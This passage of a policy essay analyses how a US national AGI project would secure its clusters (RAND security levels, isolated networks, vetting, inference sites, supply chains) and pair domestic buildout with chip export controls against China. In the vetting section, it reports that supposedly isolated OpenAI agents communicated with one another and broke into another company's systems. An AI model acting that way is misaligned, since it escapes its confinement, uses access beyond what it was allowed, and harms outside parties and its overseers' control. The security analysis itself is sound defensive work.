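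He was right that the attacks would not end the Gulf's AI plans, since construction in Abu Dhabi continued through the war. The claim about moving work is sound for ordinary cloud services, because companies keep copies of data and spare capacity elsewhere for this purpose, as CNN notes. The claim is much weaker for a large training cluster, which needs a huge number of chips working together. If a missile stopped a 1-gigawatt training run, few other sites could take it over, and those would already be busy.

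His claim about defense looks even weaker. The Emirati redesign includes air defenses, and much of the UAE's existing missile defense is American-made. Helima Croft, a strategist at RBC Capital Markets, told CNN that the attacks raise the question of how far the United States will go to defend such sites. If an American AGI project depended on one, the United States would have little choice but to defend it.

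Some of the protections against the dangers Aschenbrenner describes may make an attack more likely. The UAE gave up AI ties with China and brought in American operators, which made its clusters more obviously American. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States turned Gulf data centers into a loyalty test and then used them for its military. This cannot fully explain the strikes, because Amazon opened its Bahrain cloud region in 2019, long before the 2025 deals, but it fits Iran's stated reason for the July attack.

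Many small sites are harder to destroy than one large campus, but they are less suitable for a single training run and give spies more buildings to get into. A bunker inside a mountain would protect chips from Iranian drones, but not from the host government.

An executive at the insurer MSIG told CNN that data centers are essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and that owners can do little to harden them against bombs. Insurance costs are rising sharply, and some insurers will not cover the risk. Higher premiums would offset some of the savings from cheap energy.

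Opinions differ on whether the Gulf can recover its appeal. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, argued in April that the region had kept its main strengths, and OpenAI's new agreements suggest that at least one large customer shares that view. Phenomenal World (2026) wrote in June that it was uncertain whether the alliance with American technology companies would bring growth or acute vulnerability. The UAE is considering a redesign that would give up the convenience of a single campus, which is better evidence of how seriously it takes the threat than either publication.

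Leverage is the danger on Aschenbrenner's list that the deals of late 2026 make more plausible, and Gulf states might gain it through money before they gain it through chips. A fund that helps pay for OpenAI's next clusters could ask for favorable treatment in Abu Dhabi even if those clusters are built in the United States.

The site is still too small to give the UAE much leverage. Its first 200 megawatts could hold roughly 165,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of what the five largest American owners probably have. Filling the buildings also depends on export approvals, and Broadband Breakfast reported in 2026 that G42 had received approval for only a fraction of the chips it was promised. But at today's efficiency, the complete 5-gigawatt campus would hold 10 to 22% as much compute as those five owners have now, enough for its loss to do harm and for the UAE to gain leverage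 from a threat.

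## What it would take to secure the clusters

Building a cluster in the United States keeps it out of a foreign host's control, but foreign spies can still reach it through networks, suppliers and staff. Aschenbrenner writes that almost nothing else the country does on AI will matter unless it fixes security, because a rival who copies the finished model benefits from the spending without paying for it.

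### What needs protection, and from whom

A national project would have to protect its model weights, its algorithmic secrets and its hardware. The weights are the simplest to guard because they are one very large file that the owner can keep on a few servers. The secrets are harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can leak them in a conversation or by leaving a screen in view (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). The hardware needs protection from tampering and, as Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers showed, from destruction.

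Aschenbrenner thinks labs' algorithmic secrets need top-level protection years before model weights do. GPT-4 weights stolen in 2024 would have been obsolete within a few years, but the methods labs were inventing then could be used in every later model.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is graphite. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check against, so the German program turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake doomed the program, but it also had far less money and staff than the Manhattan Project, so secrecy was at most one reason for its failure.

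Possible thieves range from amateurs to intelligence agencies, and some thefts need little skill. According to US prosecutors, a Google engineer took AI code by pasting it into a notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account.

At the other extreme, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to the work of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge. The operation could last several years, cost up to $1 billion, and use spies and equipment that the government behind it had put in place over decades.

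### RAND's five security levels

Most later work measures security on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organization RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and, with experts' help, rated how feasible each kind of attack was for each group. They then assigned each defense to the level of the least capable group that could realistically use the attack it blocks.

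| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, insider-threat program |
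| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, occasional integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, extremely trusted suppliers |

Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it. RAND also calls for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because leading states know of software flaws that nobody else has found and can probably get through some layers.

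Even SL5 would not guarantee safety. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but a system at SL5 only as one that people could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence cannot settle this, because many successful state operations stay secret. If the pessimists are right, even a very expensive program would only delay such an attacker.

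Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that a national AI project would need SL5 only if it had to keep out a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. A project set up to beat China to AGI would almost certainly face such an adversary.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up five matching security levels for algorithmic secrets and listed 44 ways to steal them. The first two levels are mostly good practice that many labs may already follow. The top two would change how a lab works by requiring shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

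### Isolated networks

Aschenbrenner's list of measures begins with data centers that have no connection to any outside network. Isolation blocks ordinary hacking over the internet, but an attacker can still get in through an employee, a memory stick or a tampered component. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached Iran's isolated nuclear facilities and damaged centrifuges there.

Thiergart and colleagues add a second barrier. Their draft standard keeps the weights in a "weight enclave", a separate part of the isolated network, and physically limits how fast data can leave it. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the only way out carries 1 megabit per second. Copying them would take

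2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 185 days. A thief who had beaten every other defense would have to go unnoticed for half a year.

This protection could make it impossible to train one model at several sites, because the sites would need to constantly exchange updates, which can be about as large as the weights. The draft confines each enclave to one facility and requires staff to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. It acknowledges that this rule may make training across sites infeasible, and leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough.

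If they could not, a project at SL5 could train its best model only at its largest secure site. Merging the companies would still give it more chips for experiments and for running finished models, but SL5 would prevent much of the increase in training scale that the strategy expects from consolidation.

### Guarded sites and secure rooms

Guards, cameras and a response team on site protect a cluster against intruders, from a thief posing as a technician to armed raiders. Thiergart and colleagues would also require shielding that blocks radio emissions, entrances with two sets of interlocking doors, and at least two people with security clearances in the secure area at all times. These measures cost money but should barely slow research, because researchers can work from secure offices elsewhere.

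Moving the researchers into secure rooms would be much more disruptive. Aschenbrenner wants all of them to work in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a sealed space where US officials handle highly classified material. People leave phones and fitness trackers outside, and the computers have no link to outside networks. A SCIF prevents eavesdropping and makes casual leaks less likely.

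Isolating staff at a remote site could also drive people away. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup if the project required them to live in rural North Dakota. The original Manhattan Project could isolate scientists at Los Alamos partly because no private companies offered them similar work.

Nevo answered that SL5 does not require a whole lab to work in a SCIF, because most of the lab's work does not need direct access to the full weights of its best model. But he was talking about protecting weights. Aschenbrenner also wants to protect methods, which many more researchers know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to interfere more with daily work when a lab has to protect methods.

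These plans would protect secrets mainly through compartmentalization, which means that people learn only the parts they need. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough. He points to trading firms that keep valuable methods secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour. Those firms show that a private company can keep secrets from competitors, but they are weaker evidence that it could keep them from a determined intelligence agency. Compartmentalization also makes it harder for researchers to combine ideas from different teams.

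### Vetting and approvals

Background checks and continuous monitoring should catch spies, as well as employees whom a foreign government could bribe or blackmail. AI Frontiers reports that a standard US government check can take months or even years. It adds that, by some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so a project might not be able to clear many of the people it wanted.

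A senior lab researcher quoted in *America's Superintelligence Project* estimated that well over 50% of frontier researchers are foreign-born. The study describes how the Chinese government pressures researchers through their relatives and property in China. It also says that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American technology.

Excluding foreign experts could help the project's rival. In the 1950s the United States revoked the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance, and he later returned to China and led its missile program. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends a faster and more thorough clearance process, and wider use of a program that lets US national laboratories give foreign experts limited access to secrets.

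Companies can do some of the vetting themselves. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of private vetting, with interviews of both the employee and their references for the most sensitive jobs. They call this the closest companies can get to government clearances, but are unsure whether it would be enough for SL5. Aschenbrenner thinks it would not, because only a government can vet people intensively enough and threaten leakers with prison.

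He also wants several people to approve any code before it runs, so that one disloyal employee can do little harm alone. The National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve its riskiest tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files in 2013. Requiring such approval for every experiment at an AI lab could be very slow. The draft standard limits the strictest controls to the weight enclaves, where only tested and digitally signed code may run. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers and AI models can try new code in confined environments without a full review.

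Those confined environments have to be secure against the models as well. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another in July and broken into another company's systems.

### Encryption inside the chips

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware, so someone who controls the rest of the server cannot read them. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step.

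Current chips provide only part of the protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for some of it, and chipmakers do not claim that their chips stop physical attacks. Aschenbrenner warns that attackers regularly get around hardware encryption through side channels, so a project could not rely on encryption alone.

The main obstacle to securing the clusters is time. Designers need years to add security features to a chip, and a project could not add them to the millions of chips that companies already own. Replacing those chips would eliminate most of the benefit of consolidation.

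### Clusters that run models

Aschenbrenner stresses that inference clusters need as much protection as training clusters. Inference clusters also hold the model weights, and he expects them to run much of the automated AI research. He worries that projects will neglect them.

A cluster that serves the public cannot be fully isolated. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody knows how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers cannot extract its weights. Attackers can also get much of a model's capability without its weights by training a smaller model to imitate its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled one of OpenAI's models.

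A limit on outgoing data would help much less here than at a closed research site. If a billion users each received one 500-word answer a day, or about 3 kilobytes of text, the answers would total 3 terabytes a day, more than the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier example. Even with the load shared among 20 sites, each site would send out as much data as the weights contain in about two weeks. This helps explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed about such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others ineffective.

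RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that divide the system into separate parts and connect them with devices that let data flow in only one direction. It concludes that builders could construct such sites now with proven technology. But it recommends them for national security and emergency response, which have far fewer users than a public chatbot.

A project would therefore have to choose between keeping its best model inside secure sites and selling access to it to pay for the next cluster. The choice may become easier if, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, labs get more of the value of their best models from internal automated research and less from customers. Investors might still want revenue.

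### Supply chains and physical weak points

*America's Superintelligence Project*, which the company Gladstone AI published in April 2025, also considers attackers who want to destroy or disable a cluster. Its investigators interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured an AI data center with former special forces soldiers.

One of the soldiers estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of the site. The data center's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months, leaving about $2 billion of equipment idle. The study withholds the method but says that cheap additions to the site would block the simplest version of the attack, so some of the most valuable protection may be inexpensive.

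Long waits for replacement parts make such damage worse and make it hard to be selective about suppliers. Many components for power and cooling come from China, and in some cases only Chinese companies make them. A hostile government could have a manufacturer alter a part so that it leaked information or failed on command.

Inspecting parts on arrival would catch some tampering, but according to the study, it would probably not be enough against a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official said the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from the mine to installation. Moving that much industry to the United States or its allies would take years. Banning Chinese parts before then would lengthen the queues for electrical equipment that already delay new clusters.

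According to the study, perfect security is impossible. It recommends defenses good enough to show who was behind an attack, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate.

One expert who works with the leading labs, interviewed for the study, said that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". He thought SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings, because shielding and secure layouts have to be planned from the start. If he is right, a government that took over the companies' existing clusters would get compute quickly but would have to wait for new buildings to reach SL5.

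The study relies heavily on anonymous interviews and redacts many details, so outsiders cannot check its most alarming claims, including lab insiders' statements that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Its conclusion about buildings has more support. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, though he wants officials to study whether they could convert one.

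Nevo proposes to start with small government sites that run models but do not train them. Engineers would use these sites to test the security measures, and the government could move a model there in an emergency. Full-scale SL5 sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. His estimate does not separate the cost of security from the cost of chips and buildings, and an ordinary 1-gigawatt cluster already costs about $30 billion.

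The government would own these sites and run them through partnerships with industry. Several labs could, in principle, use them without merging.

### The national laboratories

The Department of Energy's national laboratories might seem a natural place for such a site because some of them already guard nuclear secrets. They also have experience with frontier AI. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer.

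However, CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* argues that working with AI companies gives attackers more ways in. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but much of the related research takes place on more open systems. Every company or university that connects to those systems adds a possible weak point. Hackers linked to China have already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect data from other targets.

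Housing the project at a nuclear laboratory would give it experienced guards, but it would also make a misunderstanding between nuclear powers more likely. If hackers broke in to steal a company's AI, US officials might think the intruders were scouting nuclear systems and retaliate more strongly than they would for commercial spying. CSIS thinks the threat of stronger retaliation may deter some attackers but raises the risk of escalation if an attack happens anyway.

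CSIS recommends treating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more federal intelligence about threats and faster help after an attack. It also wants to keep the most sensitive scientific data inside the laboratories, even if other data goes onto a shared cloud.

### Whether security would slow the project too much

Strict security could slow American labs so much that China overtakes them without stealing anything. Aschenbrenner replies that progress at 90% of full speed with the secrets kept is better than full speed with everything stolen. He adds that a single lab may be unwilling to accept a 10% slowdown if its competitors don't, but that the country would benefit if every lab did.

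This is a good argument for common rules, but it does not show that the slowdown would be only 10%, a figure he uses as an illustration. His reply also assumes that China would otherwise steal everything, that good security would stop all the theft, and that China would progress much more slowly on its own.

An invented example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose the two countries start at the same level, American labs at full speed make 12 months of progress in a year, and Chinese labs working alone make 70% as much, or 8.4 months.

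| Case | US progress (months) | Chinese progress (months) | US lead after a year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added security, everything stolen | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| No added security, theft closes half the gap | 12.0 | 10.2 | 1.8 |
| Security slows labs by 10%, nothing stolen | 10.8 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Security slows labs by 30%, nothing stolen | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Security slows labs by 50%, nothing stolen | 6.0 | 8.4 | −2.4 |

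In this example, a slowdown of 10% is clearly worth accepting. But if theft would close only half the gap, any slowdown of more than 15% leaves the United States with a smaller lead than it would have without the added security. The better Chinese labs are at research, the less of a slowdown the United States can accept. The example also leaves out compute, which a thief would still need to use stolen methods.

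The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how much the SL4 and SL5 measures would reduce productivity. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that excessive security is as harmful as theft if either lets China get ahead, and recommends spending on tools that make secure research more convenient. A separate RAND comparison of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms.

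Aschenbrenner argues that labs will be slowed down more if they delay tightening security. He expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks labs will adapt more easily if they tighten it in stages. He also thinks they can put off being able to withstand China's greatest possible effort, as long as their security improves faster than China's spying intensifies.

In June 2024 he predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but it is hard to say whether he was right, because successful spying leaves little public evidence and Chinese labs also make their own discoveries.

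### Progress by late 2026

The labs' public security commitments have been far below SL5. In its 2024 safety framework, Google DeepMind used its own scale from 0 to 4 and, according to Aschenbrenner, rated its security at 0. Nevo found that by 2025 DeepMind planned to reach only SL2, which does not protect against disloyal employees or organized criminals, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

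Labs may do more than they promise in public. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites several researchers who said that security at the leading labs had recently improved somewhat but was still completely inadequate against attacks by states. Nevo expects labs to spend too little on security, partly because of competition and partly because a company bears only a small part of the harm if a foreign state steals or secretly alters its model.

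The most ambitious work comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that Thiergart and others founded in March 2025. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft standard, though this does not commit their companies to following it. MATS, a research training program, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs.

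The draft mainly covers buildings, hardware and other items that take years to prepare. It offers no reliable way to detect poisoned training data, which an attacker could use to plant hidden behavior in a model. It also leaves measures specific to misaligned AI for a later version.

The US government has also started work on standards. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), that examines threats to AI data centers and gaps in their defenses. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for new standards for high-security AI data centers, but its recommendations are basic.

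The agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop that month listed talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data center security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified sites, existing rules rarely require enough protection against radio and other emissions. It adds that monitoring tools made for ordinary office systems may be unable to handle the volume of data in an AI cluster.

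The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* reported in June 2026 that no federal agency was responsible for leading the national response to an attack on data centers.

Even if the SL5 Task Force meets its target, the first labs will be ready one or two years after 2027, when Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive. He foresaw that a project reaching AGI before it could protect the weights would have to either continue and risk China stealing them, or pause until its security was good enough and risk losing its lead.

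## Pairing domestic buildout with chip export denial

Guarded clusters can stop a rival from copying a model, but a rival with enough chips can train its own. Plans for a national AGI project therefore combine building clusters at home with export controls that deny the rival advanced chips.

### One ratio, two policies

Building clusters at home raises the top of the compute ratio, the leader's usable compute, and denying chips to the rival lowers the bottom.

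Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2, a ratio of 5. If factories cannot make any more chips and a company sells one of the American units to China, the ratio falls to 9 ÷ 3 = 3. If factories could make an extra unit for China, the United States would keep its 10, but the ratio would still fall to about 3.3, so most of the drop comes from China's gain. Once China had 3 units, the United States would need 15 to restore the ratio of 5.

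When a country has R times as many chips as its rival, keeping one chip from the rival raises that ratio about as much as building R chips at home. A country that is already far ahead therefore gains more per chip from enforcing its export controls than from adding to its own clusters. Denial also costs taxpayers very little, though chipmakers lose sales.

Usable compute includes rented chips. If a Chinese company trains a model on chips in Malaysia that belong to an American cloud provider, those chips count toward China's usable compute while the company is using them.

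Changes in export policy quickly affect the stock of AI chips because most of that stock is new. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, 70% of the capacity in place at the end of a year was added during that year. A loophole that stays open for a year can therefore undo much of what earlier controls achieved.

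### How large the ratio is

Since 2022, 72% of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

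ChinaTalk's estimate for China is higher. One of its writers added legal shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague independently estimated how much compute China's AI companies needed and got 2.8 million. The match is reassuring, but ChinaTalk warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

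The table compares these estimates. Most refer to the end of 2025, when chipmakers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

| Compute | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 14–15 million | 72–75% of the world total |
| In China | about 2 million | 10% of the world total |
| Available to China, including rented chips | 2.7–2.8 million | ChinaTalk's two estimates |
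| Smuggled into China | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI, with a median of 660,000 |
| Rented by Chinese companies from cloud providers | 670,000–9 million | Upper and lower bounds |

By these figures, the ratio is between about 5 and 7. If the world's stock doubled or tripled in 2026 and both countries kept roughly their recent shares, the United States would end the year with 30 to 45 million H100-equivalents and China with 4 to 6 million.

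Rented compute is the largest uncertainty. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million chips and notes that cloud providers do not publish the true number. The upper bound is close to all the capacity American providers would have left after supplying American labs. It is very unlikely to be right, because the providers also use that capacity for their own services and other customers. But even 2 million rented chips would double the compute available to China.

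Export controls are only part of the reason for the gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites limited capital, and reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend more than that in a month. China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. If the controls ended, Chinese companies would buy many more chips, but they could not afford to match American purchases.

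The national ratio also overstates the advantage of any one American developer. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, slightly less than all of China had. A project that pooled the compute of the five leading American developers would have had about three times China's total. To have seven times as much, it would have needed nearly every AI chip in the United States.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2025

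In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines for making advanced chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also apply to foreign factories, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American software or equipment can need a US license.

Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed just within the limits. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100 but moves data to and from its memory faster. The faster memory access makes it much more useful for running trained models than its H100-equivalent count suggests. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

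The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled exports of some model weights. The rule was the closest US law has come to combining domestic buildout with export denial. It would have limited sales to third countries, which would have closed routes into China, and required American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build abroad to keep at least half their compute in the United States.

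The chip industry and partner governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months. Meanwhile, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not tell which parts still applied.

The administration halted direct sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100 and has more memory.

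### The H200 and the remote-access rule

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

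The Chinese government was also restricting imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s, deciding case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US licenses reportedly allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

Even one such allowance, moving 100,000 H200s from American to Chinese customers, would have lowered the ratio at the end of 2025 from 7.2 (14.4 ÷ 2.0) to 6.8 (14.3 ÷ 2.1). Ten allowances would have lowered it to about 4.5.

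In November 2026 the administration moved the other way with a rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This suggests other parts of the government had taken over a policy the Commerce Department usually runs.

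Under the rule, which took effect on November 19, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

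A cluster of 760 H100s is far too small to train a frontier model. Running for 100 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, it would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of GPT-4's training compute and about half a percent of Grok 4's. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training job across sites.

Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts some recommendation systems, the software that picks videos and posts for users.

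BIS also extended license requirements to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would send chips on to China. Customers with US headquarters are exempt, so American cloud companies can keep building there. The same rule finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

Export denial still has a large gap because Chinese companies may build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026), a SemiAnalysis article. Such a site would add to the compute on American soil, but it would also add to the compute available to China, the denominator in the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

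| Route to American technology | US rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI chips for use in China | License required; officials consider the H200 case by case |
| High-bandwidth memory and machines for making advanced chips | License required for China |
| Renting more than about 760 H100s' worth of chips abroad | The chips need a license; existing sites have until February 17, 2027 |
| AI chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | License required unless the customer has US headquarters |
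| A Chinese company's data center in the United States | Allowed, according to Nanos and colleagues |

Congress is considering further limits. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over cloud access to chips. That would give the November policy a stronger legal basis, since Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about past deployments open to challenge. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

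Another proposal would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but Congress left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2025. The idea makes the most sense when supply is fixed and a sale to China takes a chip from an American customer. The certificates that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed for chip exporters in 2026 are based on the same reasoning.

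### Smuggling and enforcement

Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips at the end of 2025, roughly a third of its compute. Without them, China would have had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and the ratio of US to Chinese compute would have been nearly 11 instead of 7. To reach the same ratio without stopping the smuggling, the United States would have needed about 7 million more H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, that would have taken about $230 billion, close to a year of spending on the scale of the Apollo program.

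This comparison overstates the case for enforcement, because only the extra chips at home can do useful work for the United States. If the smuggled chips had been blocked, Chinese companies might also have replaced some of them by renting more abroad. Even so, few other uses of public money could change the ratio as cheaply as hiring more export inspectors.

Much of the evidence for chip smuggling comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

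Nanos and colleagues found a larger mismatch with Taiwan. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China counts as trade with Taiwan only in China's figures. Many such servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell, but Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contained AI servers.

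SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be 1.2 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents at 810 to 1,275 watts each, which is near or above the top of Epoch AI's range. Chips that arrived in 2026 could explain some of the difference.

Sellers have become more cautious since November. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for some data centers with Chinese tenants, according to Nanos and colleagues. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. Other customers may take some of that capacity. If they were American, the ratio would rise both because China had less compute and because the United States had more.

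### Aschenbrenner's doubts and China's own chips

Aschenbrenner called the export controls "a huge deal" and "incredibly prescient". But in 2024 he doubted they would keep China out of the race, because he thought China could make good enough chips itself.

He began his argument with the 7-nanometer manufacturing process, which is several generations behind the best. China had shown it could make chips this way, and Nvidia had used a 7-nanometer process for the A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as an A100. An H100 was perhaps three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so China was paying only two to three times as much for the same performance.

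He added that manufacturing is a small part of what a cluster costs. By his figures, making the processor accounts for less than 5% of a GPU's price, and memory and packaging bring the total to less than 20%. GPUs in turn make up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center. If everything in the GPU cost three times as much to make, and the seller's profit in dollars stayed the same, the data center would cost at most

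(3 − 1) × 20% × 60% = 24% more.

Aschenbrenner thought China could bear a tenfold increase in chip costs "without hugely increasing datacenter costs". That holds if only the processor becomes more expensive, which would add at most 27% to the cost of a data center. If memory and packaging also cost ten times as much, the same calculation gives an increase of up to 108%. A determined government might still pay about twice as much for a data center.

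The price calculation is sound, but the number of chips China can make has been a more serious problem than their price. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia shipped 20 million H100-equivalents that year, Huawei would make fewer than 800,000. A $100 billion cluster with the same cost per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2 would contain about 3 million, so Huawei would need almost four years at that rate to make enough chips for one.

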